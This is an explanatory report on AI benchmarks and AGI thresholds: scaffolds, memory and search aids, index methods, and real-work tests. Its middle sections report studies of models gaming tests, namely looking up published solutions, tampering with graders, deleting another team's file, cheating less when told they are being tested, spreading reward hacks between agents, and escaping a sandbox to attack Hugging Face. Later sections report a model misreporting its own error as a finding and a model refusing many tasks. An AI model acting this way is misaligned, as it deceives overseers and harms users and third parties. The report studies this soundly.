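| Astra 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | How well does Astra play with the memory features OpenAI provides for it? |
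| Sol 13.3% and 38.3% (public games) | How much do those features help Sol, according to OpenAI's test? |

A Provider Adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games would complete a two-by-two grid and show whether the memory features help the stronger model more.

Some systems are also hard to classify under Chollet's distinction. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. NVIDIA describes AVO as general-purpose, so it may not be the kind of custom scaffold Chollet ruled out, but it is much more than a pair of settings. NVIDIA credits the result to the complete system.

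The dispute drew more attention because of what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on the day Astra came out. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

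In Axios' account of the briefing, Brockman's remarks were about the model as a whole, and the article doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3. TNW's statement that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score" therefore overstates the connection, at least for the briefing.

ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the result was impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Those objections would apply even if Astra had scored 99.9% with the Standard harness.

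## When long context, search and tools stand in for the ability being tested

The memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 worked only within a single session, so they wouldn't help it remember the same games in a new session a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds for a weak ability "capability contortions" and describe two cases: using a large context window in place of long-term memory, and using retrieval in place of accurate recall. In both cases, a system can do well on a test without having the ability people assume the test measures.

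### A long context in place of memory

A model with a large context window can read a whole codebase or several days of messages at the start of a session, then answer questions as if it remembered them. GPT-5's results in the ten-domain framework show why people use it this way. It got full marks for holding and updating short pieces of text, but zero out of ten for storing anything new. It is good at using text in its context, so the user or the scaffold supplies the text again each time.

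This gets expensive as the record grows. Suppose an assistant's work adds a tokens to the record every day, and the assistant rereads the whole record each morning. After d days of work,

total tokens reread = a × d(d + 1) / 2.

If the record grows by 100,000 tokens a day, it reaches 2 million tokens after 20 days. Because the assistant rereads the whole record each morning, it has read a total of 21 million tokens by the morning of day 21. The record would fill a context window of 1 million tokens after 10 days.

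Hendrycks and colleagues add that a very long context can overload the model's attention, and that relying on one fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A summary or a file of notes takes up less room, but whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

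Testing a system in a new session separates memory from the use of a long context. In one of the framework's example tests, a person asks for an address mentioned earlier that day, and a saved note would be enough to answer. In another, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. Formatting a balance sheet to "the new standard discussed this week" is harder than recalling an address because the system also has to remember a procedure and carry it out correctly. Some tests also require the system to apply a user's preferences without a reminder.

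A tester can ask the same questions under three conditions.

| Condition | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Same session | The model can use information in its context window |
| New session, memory features off | The model itself has stored the information |
| New session, memory features on | The product can carry the information over |

A model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot store anything between sessions, so it will fail under the second condition however intelligent it is. A product built on that model might still do well under the third.

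### Search in place of recall

Language models learn many facts in training but can't always recall them accurately, and they sometimes make up an answer. Retrieval reduces this problem by putting a relevant document in the context window. The model then has to read and use the document, which most models do well.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, relying on retrieval hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experience that it can update. A web search may help with the first, but no public web page records what a user told the assistant yesterday. A developer can connect retrieval to private documents, but the system still looks things up without learning from them.

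To test recall, an evaluator can ask the same questions with search off. Some questions should have false premises, such as the framework's request to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding made-up answers, but four out of six for producing ideas and words quickly.

It also matters how the test scores a model that declines to answer. Suppose two models both get 90% of questions right with search on and 70% with search off. Without search, the first model gets 5% wrong and declines to answer the other 25%, while the second gets all 30% wrong. Their accuracy is identical, but the second model is much more dangerous to use when the search tool fails or finds nothing.

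### Whether the aids are part of the system

It seems unfair to judge AI systems without their tools when we judge people with theirs. People use notes and libraries, and we don't think less of a historian for checking a date. A reader commenting on Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that human ability depends heavily on the tools and time allowed. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software.

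It is also hard to say which aids to exclude. GPT-5 took the framework's tests in "Auto" mode, in which the model sometimes writes out its reasoning before it answers. This could count as using a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic, yet the framework allows it. Cost can't be a reason to exclude an aid either, since training the model was also enormously expensive.

A deeper objection is that the framework assumes an intelligent system is a single unit, like a human mind. A future AGI might consist of several parts, none of which is very capable alone. If a tester treated one of those parts as an outside aid and switched it off, the system could fail the test even though it matches people in everything it does with all its parts working. On this view, scoring 100% might be enough to qualify as AGI, but some real AGIs would score less.

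Whether a test should allow an aid depends partly on where the aid's information comes from. Written reasoning works with information the model already has, whereas a search brings in information from outside. A test of recall should therefore exclude search, and a test of logic can allow written reasoning. Notes that the model wrote for itself are harder to classify, because the model produced the information but something else stored it.

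In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. They argued that the notebook serves as his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. An AI product's memory feature might count as the system's memory for similar reasons if it is always on and the system consults it without being asked, but a document that someone has to find and paste in would not.

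Even if the notebook counts as memory, Otto would have trouble recalling anything he didn't think to write down. The framework's harder memory tests can expose the same weakness in a product, so it makes sense to run them with the memory feature both on and off.

When GPT-5.4 was current, Todd expected an agent scaffold to improve the model's score in the framework, especially for memory, but doubted that it would bring every domain to 100%. Todd also guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to turn into a benchmark.

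Todd thinks some of the gaps between today's models and AGI are in raw skills, while others say the models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right scaffold. Even if only the scaffold were missing, Todd argues, building it would be a large part of the challenge, and we don't have AGI until someone has built it. This argument counts against claims based on what a model could do with a better scaffold. It also implies that a working scaffold should count once it exists, so Todd is more permissive than Hendrycks and colleagues.

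If the framework had counted memory features and search, and both had worked perfectly, GPT-5 could have gained up to 10 points for memory storage and 4 for avoiding made-up answers. Its total would have risen from 57% to as much as 71%, with no change to the model.

Whether a test should allow aids such as search depends on the claim attached to the threshold. A company choosing an assistant for its lawyers wants to know how useful the product will be, so it should test it with the search and memory features its staff will have. If a laboratory says that its new model has learned to remember, the test has to exclude any aid that could substitute for that ability.

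Setting a threshold for AGI is difficult because people disagree about whether it should concern the work a system can do or its mental abilities. Todd's point about scaffolds suits a definition based on work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. The stricter rule suits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on mental abilities. A system could meet one definition and not the other.

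### Reading a score with and without tools

Some developers publish scores both with and without tools for the same benchmark. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution. On 2,500 questions, the 8.3-point difference would be about 208 questions.

That is a net figure. The tools might have helped on 208 questions and hurt on none, or helped on 300 and hurt on 92. Only results for each question would show which.

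The comparison also adds code, which helps with calculation, and search, which supplies facts, at the same time. Separating their effects would take four runs: no tools, code only, search only and both. If code accounted for most of the gain, the score without tools would mainly understate how well the model can set up a problem when code does the arithmetic.

Search might raise a model's score by supplying a fact that the model still has to reason from, just as a chemist would normally look up a boiling point. It might also turn up a page that contains the exam question and its answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with search found the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. If that rate applied to Humanity's Last Exam, it would cover 75 questions and account for at most 3 of the 8.3 points. The true contribution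 would be smaller, since the model would have got some of those questions right without search.

Companies may also use different search tools, so part of Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra when both take the same exam with tools could come from a better search tool or a larger search budget.

### When the web contains the answer

Some benchmarks are much more exposed to search than an average of 3% suggests. Cybench is a set of security puzzles from "capture-the-flag" contests, in which people find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a deliberately weak program. Participants often publish their solutions after a contest. A model with open web access can look for one of these, even if it never saw the answer in training, and the test then measures its ability to search instead of its ability to find the weakness.

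A test can also contain its answers. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Pro that found Claude Opus had taken the fix from the project's history in 18% to 25% of its passes.

A benchmark made of new problems reduces the risk that a model relies on published explanations. In the results OpenAI published at launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities often have public explanations, and a model may have learned from them in training even if it can't search during the test. The new tasks may also be harder, so the 61-point drop doesn't show how much of the original score depended on published material.

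### Pass rate and solve rate

The July 2026 study by Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often models took such shortcuts. The researchers gave 22 models from seven developers 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. The models could search the web. Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, one told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them meant automatic failure.

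A language model reviewed the record of each attempt, and a program then searched the records for signs of cheating that the model had missed. People settled the remaining disagreements. The study defined cheating as searching for a published solution or trying to get the answer from the test's own computer environment. It allowed research into general techniques.

The researchers reported two rates:

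pass rate = all passes / all attempts

solve rate = passes with no sign of cheating / all attempts.

With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, a pass rate of 41.5%. Of those passes, 132 were clean, a solve rate of 26.1%, and the other 78, or 37.1% of all passes, involved cheating. Twenty-one of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no puzzles under that condition.

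Cheating often failed, too. The models tried it in 167 attempts and passed fewer than half of those.

The solve rate does not measure what the models could do, because a model that looked up a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway. The results under stricter instructions suggest that many would have. The table shows how many of the 23 puzzles each model passed, with clean passes in brackets.

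| Model | No instruction | Told to solve legitimately | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |

Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were achieved without cheating. But when told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it solved 9 without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 11 passes, then solved 20 puzzles without cheating. Both models seem to have taken shortcuts on puzzles they could mostly solve.

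Across all 22 models, the solve rate rose from 26.1% with no instruction to 34.4% with the strictest instruction not to cheat. The original pass rate of 41.5% was about 15 points above the first figure and 7 points above the second. Seven points is still enough to carry a model past a threshold, but some models that could meet a threshold honestly would have failed it if judged by their original solve rate.

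Individual results are uncertain because each attempt took place only once, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total can vary by about four puzzles from run to run. The strictest instruction may also have made some models too cautious, since Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes fell from 20 to 14.

The word "cheating" is also debatable for the first condition, because the researchers gave the models a search tool and no rule against looking for solutions. They also counted any search for solutions, even if it found nothing useful, so some of the 78 passes may not have depended on the search. These results are better evidence that the score was misleading than that the models were dishonest.

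### Why earlier estimates were lower

Earlier studies of Cybench found far less cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found cheating in about 0.3% of records in late 2025. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs. The table compares those figures with the later study's.

| Study | Share with cheating | Out of |
|---|---|---|
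| CAISI | 0.3% | All records |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | 37.1% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, told to solve legitimately | 14.7% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest instruction | 5.9% | Successful runs |

The strictest instruction brings the rate close to the April figure. Kouremetis and colleagues think earlier tests may have included instructions that already discouraged cheating. They also use a broader definition than Stein, Brown and colleagues, who counted a search only if the model had downloaded a solution. The models differed as well, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from each cause.

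Britain's AI Security Institute published results the same month. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the institute tested cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute counted actions as cheating if they were explicitly prohibited or outside the scope of the task. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Those figures are close to the 8.5% of attempts in which the models in Kouremetis and colleagues' study tried to cheat under the strictest instruction.

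Published scores rarely come with a check for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed documents from the seven developers whose models they tested. Four had evaluated their models' security skills, and none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had called Cybench saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had pass rates near 100%. For Opus 4.7, it excluded runs with cheating from its coding scores but didn't report doing the same for security.

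### Lower rates in newer models

More recent figures suggest that some developers have greatly reduced cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for some older models on the same test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and its Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. These estimates are rough; the range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

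These rates aren't directly comparable with the 37.1% from July, because Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and counts tampering with the grader, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. An agent that never does such things might still look up a published solution if nobody had told it not to.

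Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In November 2026, peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

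This was a quick test in one environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 was known to cheat there, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They do show that a model can cheat rarely on an obvious test and more often elsewhere. The ranking of models can also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's measure, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's wider set of environments.

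Cheating during a test can affect outsiders as well as inflate a score. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An agent's cheating rate when working alone may also be a poor guide to how a team of agents behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A scaffold that lets many agents share their attempts could therefore spread one agent's shortcut through the whole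 run, even if the model rarely cheats alone.

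## Whether the gain appears on other tests and in real work

A developer can train a model for many tests, but not for every task someone might give it. If a new model is generally more capable, it should do better on tasks its developer could not have prepared for, such as newly written problems or a company's ordinary work. If the developer improved it only for one benchmark, the gain should appear only on that benchmark and others like it.

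### One scale for many benchmarks

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts such results on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and estimates their difficulty from the models' results. The ten-domain AGI score instead uses equal weights, which its designers chose.

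The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which is its index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows Epoch AI's example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

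| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that improves from 145 to 150 should gain 24 points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML. A single general improvement would produce both gains, although the difference between them might look like a sign of tuning for ARC-AGI.

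A model's index value can change after the model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results. GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 in an early analysis and 169 in October 2026, so it would have missed a threshold of 168 at first and passed it later.

### A score well above the prediction

Suppose a model with an index value of 140 scores 60% on ARC-AGI, where the formula predicts 25%. Some difference is normal, and Epoch AI's method estimates how much:

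standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ)).

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise for a model expected to score 50%. If s is 10 points, the standard deviation at an expected score of 25% is about 8.7 points. The model's score is then four standard deviations above its expected score, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

Such a score shows that the model is better at this benchmark than at the others, but not why. The cause could be leaked answers, practice, a special scaffold or a real strength. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google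 DeepMind optimised for different things.

A real strength or weakness should also show up on other tests of the same skill. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* calculates a separate index value for each field, giving Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on a new set of 206 professional tasks. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. One odd benchmark is unlikely to explain the same weakness in two related models on largely different tasks.

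A suspiciously high score also raises the index value that the prediction depends on, so calculating the prediction without that benchmark is fairer, especially for a model with few results. Epoch AI includes models with as few as four usable scores.

### What the index cannot detect

A developer that practises for all 41 benchmarks might raise every score by as much as a real gain of 5 index points would. The index would then rise by 5, no score would look unusual, and the formula would give the same result as for a model that is more capable in general.

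Inflation on a single benchmark can also go undetected if every developer practises for it equally. Raising every model's effective capability on one benchmark by 5 points has the same effect on scores as lowering its difficulty by 5, so the benchmark looks easier. If only some developers practise, the benchmark may look noisier, which makes each inflated score seem less unusual.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks and that the index may therefore overestimate some models. It runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps guard against selective reporting. But a model optimised for a benchmark will do well on it whoever runs the test. Detecting inflation across the whole index requires testing models on tasks outside it.

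### Why scores may track capability

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But their data cover several years of progress, and a 2025 model will beat a much older one on almost any benchmark. Agreement is probably weaker among the current leading models, which are the ones likely to be near a threshold.

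Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, even though the method uses no information about compute. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of four Llama models, each family sharing a training recipe but varying in compute. On average, using ten times as much compute raised capability by 0.39 units on the paper's scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. Training aimed at benchmarks does not easily explain this rise, since it presumably made up no larger a share of the training for the larger models in a family. Larger models may, however, be better at memorising any answers that leaked.

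The combined number also predicts a model's time horizon, a different measure estimated by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a task can take a person before the model's success rate falls below a set level. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the two measures on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The combined number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average, which fits the other doubts about that benchmark. But time horizons also come from benchmark tasks, so these results show only agreement between tests.

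### Fifty unpublished physics problems

New problems provide stronger evidence, because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research-level problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. It describes them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which use known techniques to extend a known result. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

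One problem asks for the "Page time", a quantity from black-hole physics, in a four-dimensional model. A 2020 paper solved a five-dimensional version. To answer the problem, an agent has to recognise the connection, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors needed about a day, even with the original calculations to work from.

The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each one solved.

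| Model | Scaffold | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

Astra solved 49 problems, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem attempted. The one it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Astra at first appeared to get several more wrong, but the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions.

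Astra had clearly learned a lot of physics from the literature, since it did almost as well without web search. But the problems also required it to adapt what it had learned. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without making the necessary changes.

The exact score is still somewhat uncertain. A few contributors used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. One run of 50 problems is also a small sample, so Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. GLM's lower score with web search came largely from one early sign error, which carried through a set of linked problems.

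On the 602 text-only test questions in *Physics* (2025), an older public test of university-level problems, Astra scores 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2%, a difference of about 13 questions. On the unpublished problems, DeepSeek solved barely half as many as Astra. DeepSeek may have practised more on textbook problems, but the index's formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that two models can both score near the top of an easy test and still be far apart on a harder one.

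AI agents have also solved open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, with no published solutions to copy. These successes show that agents can solve such problems, but not how often, because nobody publishes a full list of the problems on which they failed.

### An old game and its sequel

Epoch AI tested whether models were relying on prior knowledge by having them play the video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The original came out nearly a decade ago, so there is plenty of advice about it online. The sequel came out in 2026. The models played both games at their hardest settings, although the sequel's is easier.

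| Player | Wins in the original | Wins in the sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimate) | 85% | 95% |

To allow for the difference in difficulty, we can compare the odds of winning (wins divided by losses). Astra's odds were about 2.6 times higher in the sequel than in the original, and the top players' odds were 3.4 times higher. If Astra had relied mostly on remembered advice about the original, it should have fallen much further behind people in the sequel. This is only a rough check, because the human figures are estimates and many of the original game's strategies may still work.

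### Published scores and other people's results

Developers sometimes publish higher scores for their models than outside testers get, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. A newer example is from September 2026, when Anthropic reported 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta's table showed 68.3% for the same model, according to Marie.

But on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported a lower score for Opus 5 than Meta did. Meta also listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 46.7% on that benchmark, while Anthropic listed it at 19.6%. If developers inflated only their own models' scores, Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 should have been higher than Meta's on both benchmarks, so different test settings explain the mixed results better.

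An independent result can also be too low. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing should get about 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat because the model often lost credit for answering in the wrong format. Even a large gap between published and independent scores therefore needs an explanation before anyone concludes that the published score is inflated.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

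Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests, but software maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the project. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists the scores Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
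| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 29.3% |

Fable 5's FrontierCode score suggests that maintainers would reject most of its work, at least on that set of tasks, whereas someone who saw only its SWE-bench score might expect it to handle nearly any bug. The 66-point difference doesn't show how much of the SWE-bench score was inflated, since FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder. If maintainers reviewed the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests, the share they rejected would show how much the grading standard matters on the same tasks.

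### Ordinary work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

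*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, with work that met 65% of the requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. A human employee who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for changes. OpenAI had advertised a score of 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4.

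The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

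The overall result was the same for newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the capabilities index.

Success rates are even lower on freelance work. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's launch managed 2.5%. Some of the increase came from better scaffolds, so it doesn't measure model improvement alone.

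### Reconciling the two kinds of evidence

A shared ability can explain most of the variation in scores and still leave room for inflation. Suppose models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the shared ability explains 81% of their variance. The typical error in predicting one model's score is then

20 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 9 points.

A developer could add 5 points to a model's score through practice on one benchmark without noticeably weakening the correlation between benchmarks. The high correlations that Ho and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that benchmarks as a whole measure something real, but they don't help much in judging whether a model that scored 86% would have passed an 85% threshold without that practice.

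The physics and office results are also less contradictory than they look. TheoPhysEval's problems are well defined, and a program can check their answers. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after choosing a theory, a question and a way to make the question precise. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction and at choosing interesting problems. Epoch AI's tasks included some of the work that comes before a calculation, and the models struggled with it.

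Both kinds of evidence suggest that the progress is real. The models that scored highest on Epoch AI's office tasks in October were also near the top of its index, and success on freelance projects has risen several-fold. Benchmark scores therefore seem to be a better guide to which models are stronger than to how much of a job they can do.

Measures of real work can also mislead, depending on which tasks they include. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If they had kept it as a twelfth task, with equal weight and full marks for Fable 5.1, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks it could take over would have gone from none to one. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will keep showing that models can't do the job, however many tasks they take over. Chandra and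 colleagues avoided this by keeping problems that AI could solve.

Grading is also harder, because someone has to decide whether a chart is clear enough, whereas a physics answer is a number. Epoch AI's tasks also come from a single small organisation with a house style, so other employers might get quite different results. And meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean doing 65% of the work, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones, or a colleague may be able to meet them in a few minutes.

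Economic data can't easily settle the question either. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI noted early in 2026 that the economic effects of AI were still muted, and took this as a sign that the benchmark missed part of the work. That may be right, but companies also need time to adopt a new tool and reorganise around it, so the effects would probably have lagged even if the benchmark had covered all of the work.

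## How to set a threshold that is harder to game

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much of a job a model can do, so anyone setting a threshold should first decide what a pass is supposed to prove. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is a good example because it is detailed and companies regularly advertise the scores it governs.

### The ability and the system being judged

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define the ability precisely, state what the test leaves out and measure the ability's components separately. "Good at reasoning" is too vague. ARC-AGI-3 uses a narrower definition that people can check, based on how few actions a system needs to complete unfamiliar games compared with people.

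The definition should also specify how much preparation is allowed. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ARC Prize says it wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for these games. It can refuse a scaffold that contains game strategies, but it can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't reliably exclude a model trained on thousands of similar games.

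A threshold also needs to specify whether it applies to a model or to a whole system. Suppose a contract signed in April 2026 had required "85% on ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, so the contract would not have settled whether it passed. The contract would have needed to name the scaffold and a dated version of the rules.

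A model's name can be ambiguous when the product also uses another model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks on which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The testers reported results for all tasks, which suit a threshold for the product, and for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, which suit a claim about the model, although the tasks it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

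### Who runs the test

ARC Prize runs its own tests on hidden questions and recognises only those scores as verified. It also accepts donations from AI companies and announced five of them as sponsors when it launched its verification programme in November 2025. Under its policy, sponsors can't see the hidden questions or delay results, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the methods, but not every result.

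In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a more serious conflict of interest at Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboard and also sells training data. If the tasks it sells resemble the ones it uses to test models, its customers' models have an advantage.

The US standards agency, NIST, sells no such products. Under its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps private. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and participation is voluntary, so it can't yet support a threshold for leading models.

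ARC Prize also tests only companies whose commercial service earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push developers towards models that work generally. This is weak protection, because a company can sell a generally useful model and still train it on ARC-style puzzles.

### Public, semi-private and private questions

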